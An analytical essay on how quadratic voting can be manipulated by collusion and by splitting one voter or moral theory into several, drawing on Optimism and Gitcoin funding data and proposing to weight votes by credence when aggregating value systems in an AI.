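Yu and colleagues tested several voting rules on a programme in which Optimism, a blockchain network, pays projects that have already proved useful. Selected voters decide how to divide the money. Optimism used quadratic voting in the first round, the mean of the votes in the second, and versions of the median in the third and fourth.

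The researchers simulated 10,000 rounds with 133 voters and 374 projects. In the attack by voters on the quadratic rule, two people split their votes evenly between their favourite projects. In the attack by projects, several projects asked their supporters to divide their votes among the whole group. The score is the sum of the squared changes in the projects' percentage shares, as a percentage of the sum of the squared original shares, so a score of zero means that no project's share changed.

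| Voting rule | Attack by voters | Attack by projects |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.013 to 0.018 | About 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.4 to 0.5 | 9,050 to 9,250 |
| Median | 0.04 to 0.07 | 9,140 to 9,300 |

Yu and colleagues, who received some of their funding from the Optimism Foundation, conclude that quadratic voting resists manipulation best. Their simulations only weakly support that ranking, because the attacks differed between rules. Under the mean and the median, the attackers gave almost nothing to every project outside their own group. That moves far more money than the attack on quadratic voting, in which two people shared their votes. Another weakness is that the score measures how much the results changed, not how much the colluders gained.

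The low quadratic scores don't predict how much collusion would matter in a small group of value systems either. Two colluders among 133 voters hold 1.5% of the votes, so even a 40% increase in their influence barely changes the result. The simulated votes also divided a sum of money, so a small change in votes moved only a small amount of money. In a yes-or-no vote, a small change can reverse the result, as it did for C's project, which failed by one vote.

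### Secret ballots

Pacts are harder to enforce if nobody can prove how they voted, and Georgescu and colleagues consider complete secrecy the main protection. Park and Rivest explain in *Towards Secure Quadratic Voting* why secrecy is harder to achieve under quadratic voting. A published list of the amounts spent can reveal a deal even without names, so hiding which side each person chose isn't enough.

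In Park and Rivest's example, a vote costs one cent and someone tells two voters who already share his views to spend exactly $42.13 each. He can check the list of payments for that unusual amount. Even if he refunds both voters in full, he gets about 130 votes for $84.26, while one person would have to pay $168.52 for the same number. Park and Rivest illustrate the secrecy they want with blocks of wax. Voters buy wax in proportion to their votes and drop it into a box for their side, and officials melt the contents of each box before weighing them. Each side's total is then public, but the sizes of the individual blocks are lost.

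Park and Rivest say they don't try to solve collusion itself. Secrecy prevents partners from checking how each other voted, but friends who trust one another can still collude.

Secret ballots are also easy to work out in a small group. Suppose A keeps its pact with B and B breaks it, so the vote on A's project ties and the project fails. A knows that it cast 3 votes in favour and can predict C's 3 votes against, so it can infer that B cast none. A designer could announce only whether each proposal passed, but an unexpected defeat would still make A suspicious. If the programs can read each other's code before the vote, hiding the ballots afterwards achieves very little.

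### Discounts for voters who act together

A designer could instead give less weight to support from closely connected voters. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* describes such a method at Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods that had used ordinary quadratic funding. The method sorts contributors into groups and compares the groups in pairs. For each pair, it ignores anyone who belongs to both groups and adds a subsidy only if contributors from each group support the project. Organisers used this method, alone or blended with the old formula, in 32 of the 38 funding rounds after its introduction in late 2023.

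The method also works for votes. If A and B each put 25 credits against C's project, they normally get 5 votes each, or 10 in total. If the program treats them as one group, they get √50, or about 7.1 votes, as a single voter would for the same 50 credits. C's project, with 9 votes in favor, then survives.

A and B can still defeat C's truthful ballot by raising their spending from 44 credits each to about 51. But with the discount, they can no longer protect their plan against every reply. Acting as one voter, they have 200 credits, and they would need more than 300 to defend three issues against all of C's credits.

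The hard part is deciding whom to group together. Gitcoin once grouped donors only if they had supported exactly the same set of projects. It dropped that rule because colluders could avoid being grouped by adding tiny donations to different projects. A and B could disguise their pact the same way, by casting tiny votes on unrelated issues.

The discount also penalises honest agreement. One of the eight organisers the researchers interviewed complained that people lost influence when they independently reached the same conclusion about a project. This would be a serious fault in moral decisions. If two very different theories both condemn an act, their agreement seems a good reason to avoid it, but a program that uses only the ballots might discount that agreement as collusion.

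In simulations with 25 people, the new method came at least as close to the best level of funding as ordinary quadratic funding did, even when the groups were a poor guide to who cared about whom. But although those people cared about one another's welfare, they chose their contributions separately, so the simulations don't test how well the discount would withstand a deliberate pact.

### Pooling everyone's votes

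Another possible defence is to make private pacts unnecessary. After the vote closes, a program could pair up the voters, average the two ballots in each pair, and scale the result up until both voters have spent their whole budgets. Everyone would then get the savings that colluders arrange for themselves.

However, the program rewards lying. Suppose again that A cares only about issue 1 and B only about issue 2. If both vote truthfully, the program gives each issue 14.1 votes. If A instead reports 1.4 votes for issue 1 and 9.9 against issue 2, most of B's support for issue 2 cancels out. The average then points almost entirely towards issue 1, and after scaling, issue 1 has about 19.9 votes and issue 2 only 1.4, so nearly all of B's budget is spent on A's issue.

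Averaging all the ballots at once would avoid this takeover, but it would not stop the pact against C, because every total would keep its sign.

### Votes computed from known values

If a designer knows what each moral theory values, a program can compute the truthful votes, so the theories have no votes to trade. A's ballot is then (9, −3, −3, −1), whatever B offers. This defence works better the more closely the designer can inspect the voters. Secret ballots, however, become less effective as voters get better at inspecting one another.

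It doesn't protect parties who report their own values. A and B could both claim that their real intensities are (3, 3, −5, −1). The program would scale up these figures to use the full budget, and C's project would fail again. Braverman's mechanism has the same limitation, because its guarantee of truthful reporting covers only the case where one participant lies while the others' behaviour stays fixed. Braverman accepts that collusion is sometimes unavoidable even without money, but adds that money makes collusion easier for parties who don't trust each other.

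If trained networks cast the votes, as in Nash voting, a designer can compare each ballot with the theory it represents. A vote for something harmful by that theory's standards would be suspicious. But A and B can collude without such votes. If they cast (4, 0, −5, −1) and (0, 4, −5, −1), for 42 credits each, both of their projects pass and C's fails, although neither votes against its own values on any issue. The designer would also have to check the relative sizes of the votes, but these can change without collusion when a network saves credits on an issue it expects to lose. Computing the votes directly would be simpler than checking them this way.

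### When a pact is an ordinary compromise

Some people would object to calling any of this collusion, because legislators support each other's bills and parties with different goals form coalitions. The moral parliament relies on similar deals. Discouraging such cooperation can also do harm. Half of the organisers interviewed at Gitcoin worried that its discount gave people less reason to take part, and *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* describes the same tension between preventing collusion and building a community.

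This reply is strong for ordinary majority voting, which ignores how much each system cares. In the three-system example, a deal to pass all three projects would raise every system's gain from 0 to 3.

Truthful quadratic votes already take intensity into account, so a deal has much less to improve. The votes select the package with the highest sum of normalised values. A pact that made some systems better off without hurting any other would raise that sum above its maximum, which is impossible. So if all systems would otherwise vote truthfully on a fixed list of independent issues, a pact that benefits all its members must harm at least one system outside it.

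Collusion can harm the excluded system much more than it benefits the colluders. In the other version of the example, each project is worth 7 to its supporter and −5 to each of the other two systems, and truthful votes reject all of them. A and B could pass their own projects if both voted (3, 3, −4, −1), which uses only 35 credits each. They would gain 2 each, and C would lose 10.

Pacts can still help everyone when the votes wouldn't otherwise be truthful or when the list leaves something out. In the earlier dispute over proposal 1, A and B could both refuse to give way and so lose proposal 2, which they both wanted. If they promised to vote truthfully, they would gain 7 and 1 instead of nothing. The supporters of fertility and contraception programmes could also agree to add malaria nets to the list. A designer has little reason to prevent these ordinary compromises.

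An excluded system can also compete for a partner. When A and B plan to take 6 each at C's expense, C can offer to help B pass its project and defeat the other two. B would then gain 9, and C would lose 3 instead of 6. A could then offer C a deal that passes both of their projects and gives them 6 each. No agreement is safe from a better offer, not even the one that gives all three systems 3, because any two of them can get 6 by leaving out the third. This instability means that no system has to remain the victim. C loses that protection if A and B can bind themselves before C knows about their plan, so a designer who allows pacts should make them public and leave time for other offers before they take effect.

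## Splitting one value system into several

If one value system splits into several nominal ones, all the parts favor the same outcome, so none has a reason to cheat the others, whereas partners in a pact may gain by breaking it. Whether the parts gain anything from splitting depends on how the designer turns weights into votes.

Suppose the designer divides a fixed stock of credits among the systems in proportion to their weights. A system with *B* credits and a single concern casts √*B* votes. If it splits into *k* equal parts with the same preferences, each part has *B*/*k* credits, and together they cast

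*k* × √(*B*/*k*) = √*k* × √*B*.

Two parts cast 1.4 times as many votes as the undivided system, and a hundred parts cast ten times as many. With several issues, each part casts a smaller copy of the original ballot, so *k* parts still cast √*k* times as many votes. By the same arithmetic, two colluding voters gain a factor of √2 in the analysis by Yu and colleagues, but a system that splits itself needs no partner. If every vote took the same number of credits, splitting would gain nothing, because half the credits would buy half the votes.

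### Two kinds of deontology

Ecoffet and Lehman work through a version of the trolley problem in which an agent gives 40% credence to deontology, the duty-based theory, and 60% to utilitarianism. The total budget is 1, and each theory spends its whole share on its preferred action. Deontology casts √0.4, or about 0.63, votes for doing nothing. Utilitarianism casts √0.6, or about 0.77, votes for switching the trolley to the other track, so the agent switches.

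The designer then learns of a subtle distinction between two forms of deontology and gives each 20% credence. Both still favour doing nothing, so together they cast 2√0.2, or about 0.89, votes for it, and the agent does nothing. The last two rows of the table continue the example.

| Parts of deontology | Parts of utilitarianism | Votes for doing nothing | Votes for switching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
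| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.77 | Switch |
| 2 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.77 | Do nothing |
| 2 | 2 | 0.89 | 1.10 | Switch |
| 4 | 2 | 1.26 | 1.10 | Do nothing |

If each side divides its credence equally among its parts, the side with the larger product of credence and number of parts wins. A theory with 5% credence and twenty equal variants therefore outvotes an undivided theory with 95%.

*Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that a value system gains the most votes by splitting evenly, but an uneven split can be enough to win. If deontology splits into variants with 37% and 3% credence, they cast 0.61 and 0.17 votes, and their total of 0.78 narrowly beats utilitarianism.

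### Why the number of theories is arbitrary

Most moral theories have many variants. Utilitarians disagree about whether welfare consists of pleasure or satisfied preferences, and about whether an act's actual or expected results make it right. Ecoffet and Lehman add that a philosopher examining an edge case may always discover that what looked like one theory is really two.

Splitting causes trouble for other methods too. Newberry and Ord describe someone with 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten variants. If this person follows the single most credible theory, egoism wins by 10% to 9%. Under divided budgets, splitting helps utilitarianism instead, raising its votes from three times egoism's to about nine and a half times. Gustafsson and Torpman have proposed a rule for telling theories apart, but Newberry and Ord think it has problems of its own. The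 moral parliament doesn't need such a rule to allocate its seats, since ten variants with 9 seats each have the same 90 seats as one theory.

This problem can arise without anyone cheating. A philosopher who lists the theories will probably draw finer distinctions within the tradition they know best, and dividing that tradition's budget among the resulting theories would give it extra votes.

Parties to a shared AI could split on purpose. If a program represents one party, its owner could run ten copies and register each as a member. Ten copies that share the original's credits cast 3.2 times as many votes as the original would. If every registered member receives a full budget, as in ordinary quadratic voting, the copies cast ten times as many.

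### Multiplying votes by weight

Ecoffet and Lehman fix this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence. In the trolley case, each theory casts 1 vote. Deontology gets 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 as a single theory, and 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 when split in two. Utilitarianism gets 0.6 and wins either way.

The repair works like an electorate of a hundred voters, each representing one percentage point of credence and having a full budget. Forty of them vote as deontologists whether the designer treats them as one group or two.

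In the general proof, let *w* be a system's weight and *B* the budget that every system receives. A ballot **v** lists the system's votes on all the issues, and its length ‖**v**‖ can be at most √*B*. The program counts the ballot as *w***v**. Suppose the system splits into parts with weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₖ that add up to *w*.

1. If every part casts the ballot **v**, the program counts *w*₁**v** + … + *w*ₖ**v** = *w***v**, exactly as before.
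2. If the parts coordinate and cast different ballots **v**₁, …, **v**ₖ, the length of their weighted sum is at most *w*₁‖**v**₁‖ + … + *w*ₖ‖**v**ₖ‖, which is at most *w*√*B*. The undivided system could therefore have cast a ballot with the same effect.

So identical parts gain nothing, even if they vote tactically. The proof assumes that systems can cast fractional votes and that the parts know no more than the original system. It doesn't rule out gains from pacts between distinct systems.

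A designer can get the same result by making each part's budget proportional to the square of its weight. A part with half the weight then gets a quarter of the credits and casts half as many votes.

The repair reduces the power of small systems. Suppose one system has a weight of 10% and cares about a single issue, while its opponent has 90% and cares equally about 25 issues, including that one. If they divide 100 credits by weight, the small system wins that issue with √10 ≈ 3.2 votes against √(90/25) ≈ 1.9. If each instead gets 100 credits and the program multiplies votes by weight, the small system loses with 0.1 × √100 = 1 against 0.9 × √(100/25) = 1.8.

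Dividing budgets protects the small system here only because of how the designer counted its opponents. If the designer instead counts the opponent as nine theories with 10% each, those theories cast 5.7 votes in total under divided budgets, and the small system loses there too. So I don't think the repair gives up anything worth keeping.

### Who sets the weights, and parts that differ

Multiplying votes by weight helps only if splitting leaves the total weight unchanged. Ecoffet and Lehman assume fixed credences, which might come from the designer's own beliefs or a survey of the people affected. A designer with no firm beliefs might instead give every theory on the list the same credence. Deontology and utilitarianism would then get half each, but splitting deontology into two theories would raise its share to two thirds. The designer can avoid this by dividing credence between broad families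 first and then within each family, although someone still has to choose the families.

Parties that share an AI could agree to fix their shares at the start and require any later copy to take its weight from the original's share, so that a party would gain nothing by registering copies. They would also need a rule for admitting new members, because a party could otherwise present a copy as a newcomer with a claim to its own share.

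Ecoffet and Lehman claim immunity to splitting only where the parts' preferences are unchanged. Suppose two forms of deontology each have a weight of 0.2 and a budget of 100 credits. Their intensities on two issues are (4, 3) and (4, −3), so they agree about issue 1 and disagree about issue 2. A rival with a weight of 0.6 casts 6 votes against them on issue 1, which count for 3.6 after weighting.

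| How the designer treats the two forms | Ballots | Weighted votes on issue 1 | Result on issue 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As separate theories | (8, 6) and (8, −6) | 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 | They lose |
| As one theory with their average values | (10, 0) | 0.4 × 10 = 4.0 | They win |

Merging helps here because the two forms stop spending credits against each other on issue 2. Ecoffet and Lehman also recommend merging theories that share a common scale, the fix suggested earlier for Human Welfare and Animal Welfare. The result still depends somewhat on how the designer groups theories.

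The effect is small when the two forms differ only slightly. If they had intensities of (4, 0.4) and (4, −0.4), they would get 3.98 weighted votes on issue 1 as separate theories and 4.0 as one. Under divided budgets, splitting them would increase their votes by about 41%.

### Duplicate accounts in blockchain votes

Splitting is a familiar problem in online voting, where computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. Bennett and colleagues study it in organisations whose members vote with tokens recorded on a blockchain. Under quadratic voting, a wallet with *a* tokens gets √*a* votes, a rule meant to limit the power of large holders. But anyone can get more votes by opening more wallets and dividing their tokens among them.

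Bennett and colleagues recalculated 50 past votes at five such organisations under several voting rules. With one vote per token, an attacker at Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, would have needed tokens worth about $303 million on average to match everyone else's votes. Under the quadratic rule, an attacker using many wallets would have needed only about $75,000 for tokens and fees. The same money in one wallet would have bought only 1/259 of the votes needed. These figures assume that other holders each kept their tokens in one wallet and didn't turn out in greater numbers to resist.

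Charging a fee for each wallet weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. If each wallet uses up *c* tokens in fees, an attacker with *a* tokens and *n* wallets gets

*n* × √(*a*/*n* − *c*) votes.

The attacker's vote total is largest with *n* = *a*/(2*c*) wallets, which gives *a*/(2√*c*) votes. With 10,000 tokens and a fee of 1, the attacker opens 5,000 wallets and casts 5,000 votes, compared with about 100 from a single wallet. Quadrupling the fee only halves the total to 2,500. At either fee, an attacker with twice the tokens gets twice the votes.

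The quadratic rule was supposed to stop votes in a blockchain organisation from being proportional to wealth, but value systems are meant to have influence in proportion to their weight. Multiplying each system's votes by its weight openly gives all of them the proportional influence that only systems that split themselves would otherwise get.

### Gitcoin's funding rounds

The best-documented attacks on a working quadratic system targeted Gitcoin. Its donors spend their own money, and their donations determine how the platform divides a separate pool of matching funds. According to *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, the quadratic formula gives each project a provisional subsidy, and Gitcoin then scales all the subsidies to fit the pool.

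Splitting is more powerful under this formula than in a vote, because the formula squares the sum of the square roots. A donor who divides a donation among *k* accounts multiplies the project's provisional funding by *k*, rather than by √*k* as in a vote. If someone gives a project $100 from one account, the formula adds nothing. If they give $10 from each of ten accounts, the project's provisional funding is (10 × √10)² = $1,000, of which $900 is subsidy. Suppose a second project has ten real donors who give $10 each, and the pool holds $1,000. The second project would receive the whole pool without the false accounts, but with them each project gets $500.

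Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* reports how many accounts the platform flagged in four rounds. The estimated share of duplicates is based on human reviews of sampled accounts.

| Round | Accounts flagged | Estimated share of duplicates | Flags per estimated duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 853 | 6.4% | 0.83 |
| 12 | 8,100 | 16.4% | 1.70 |
| 13 | 2,071 | 14.1% | 0.84 |
| 14 | 16,073 | 22.1% | 1.62 |

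In round 14, Gitcoin flagged 16,073 of 44,886 contributors but estimated that only about 9,900 were duplicates. At least 6,000 of the flagged accounts were therefore probably genuine. Gitcoin blames this partly on a cut in human reviews, from 12,000 in the previous round to 3,000. Many of the duplicates belonged to people who hoped the projects would later give free tokens to donors. These people weren't trying to divert matching funds, but their duplicates had the same effect on the matching pool.

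Bernardineli (2021), in *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12*, puts the share of duplicates in that round at 16.4% or 26.3%, depending on whether the count includes accounts that Gitcoin had barred from affecting the match. By the higher figure, Gitcoin hardly over-flagged.

#### Changes in the defences

Gitcoin first combined these flags with a bonus for donors who proved their identity. Donors could raise the weight of their donations from 50% to as much as 150% by linking accounts on services such as GitHub and Google. But ordinary accounts are easy to create, and Gitcoin's *Insights from GR15 Identity analysis* found that they might be only weak evidence that a donor is a real person.

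Gitcoin's *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20* acknowledges that no quadratic funding formula can stop duplicates completely if it uses only donation data. Starting with the GG20 funding round, Gitcoin combined the discount for similar donors, described earlier as a defence against collusion, with a program that uses a wallet's past transactions to estimate whether its owner is genuine.

This was still the approach in April 2025, when 9,991 donors took part in a round with $600,000 in matching funds. One participant in the discussion below Gitcoin's *GG23 OSS Program Quadratic Funding Results* (2025) compared a project that raised $80 from 41 people and received a $5,298 match with another that raised $250 from 79 people and received a $356 match. Another alleged that some projects were sending money to verified accounts, which then donated it back. Gitcoin said it was investigating.

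In Gitcoin's October 2025 funding round, donors needed a minimum identity score, and only donations above $1 counted. *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (Gitcoin, 2025) reports that the organisers also looked for duplicates by hand, but that removing them would have made no practical difference to the results. This is encouraging, although the organisers could only check for duplicates they recognised. The defences also affected ordinary supporters. One project, Recon, came fifth by donations but 28th by matching funds, because only nine of its donations qualified and four of those came from people who had supported nothing else.

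Participation had fallen sharply by then. Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective* reports 28,190 donors in late 2024 and 1,286 in October 2025. The later round had far fewer projects and a much smaller pool, so the fall is weak evidence about the identity checks. Gitcoin planned a single-theme round for 2026, funded mostly with outside money, and by June, Gitcoin (2026) was turning its attention to the social effects of AI.

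### Which defences suit value systems

Programs are easy to copy, so identity checks could work for parties to a shared AI if they apply to the people or organisations behind each program. Moral theories can't be checked this way because they have no owners.

A minimum credence would work roughly like the minimum donation. If a theory needs at least 5% credence to get a budget, a theory with 40% can split into at most eight parts, which limits its gain under divided budgets to a factor of √8, or about 2.8. But the rule would also exclude unpopular theories that nobody had split, and protecting those theories is a large part of the case for vote budgets.

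Bennett and colleagues suggest requiring a proposal to pass a second vote in which influence is proportional to tokens. A designer could add a similar vote with influence proportional to credence, but in the earlier example with three favourite projects, it would have worked like majority rule and blocked all three.

Discounts for similar voters carry over most directly to value systems. A designer also has better evidence than Gitcoin, because a program can compare what two theories recommend in thousands of imaginary cases. The designer would still have to decide how similar two theories must be to count as one. Gitcoin's reviewers had to determine whether one person controlled several accounts, which is a factual question. There may be no fact about whether two forms of deontology are one theory or two, which is a good reason to prefer a voting rule that doesn't need the answer.
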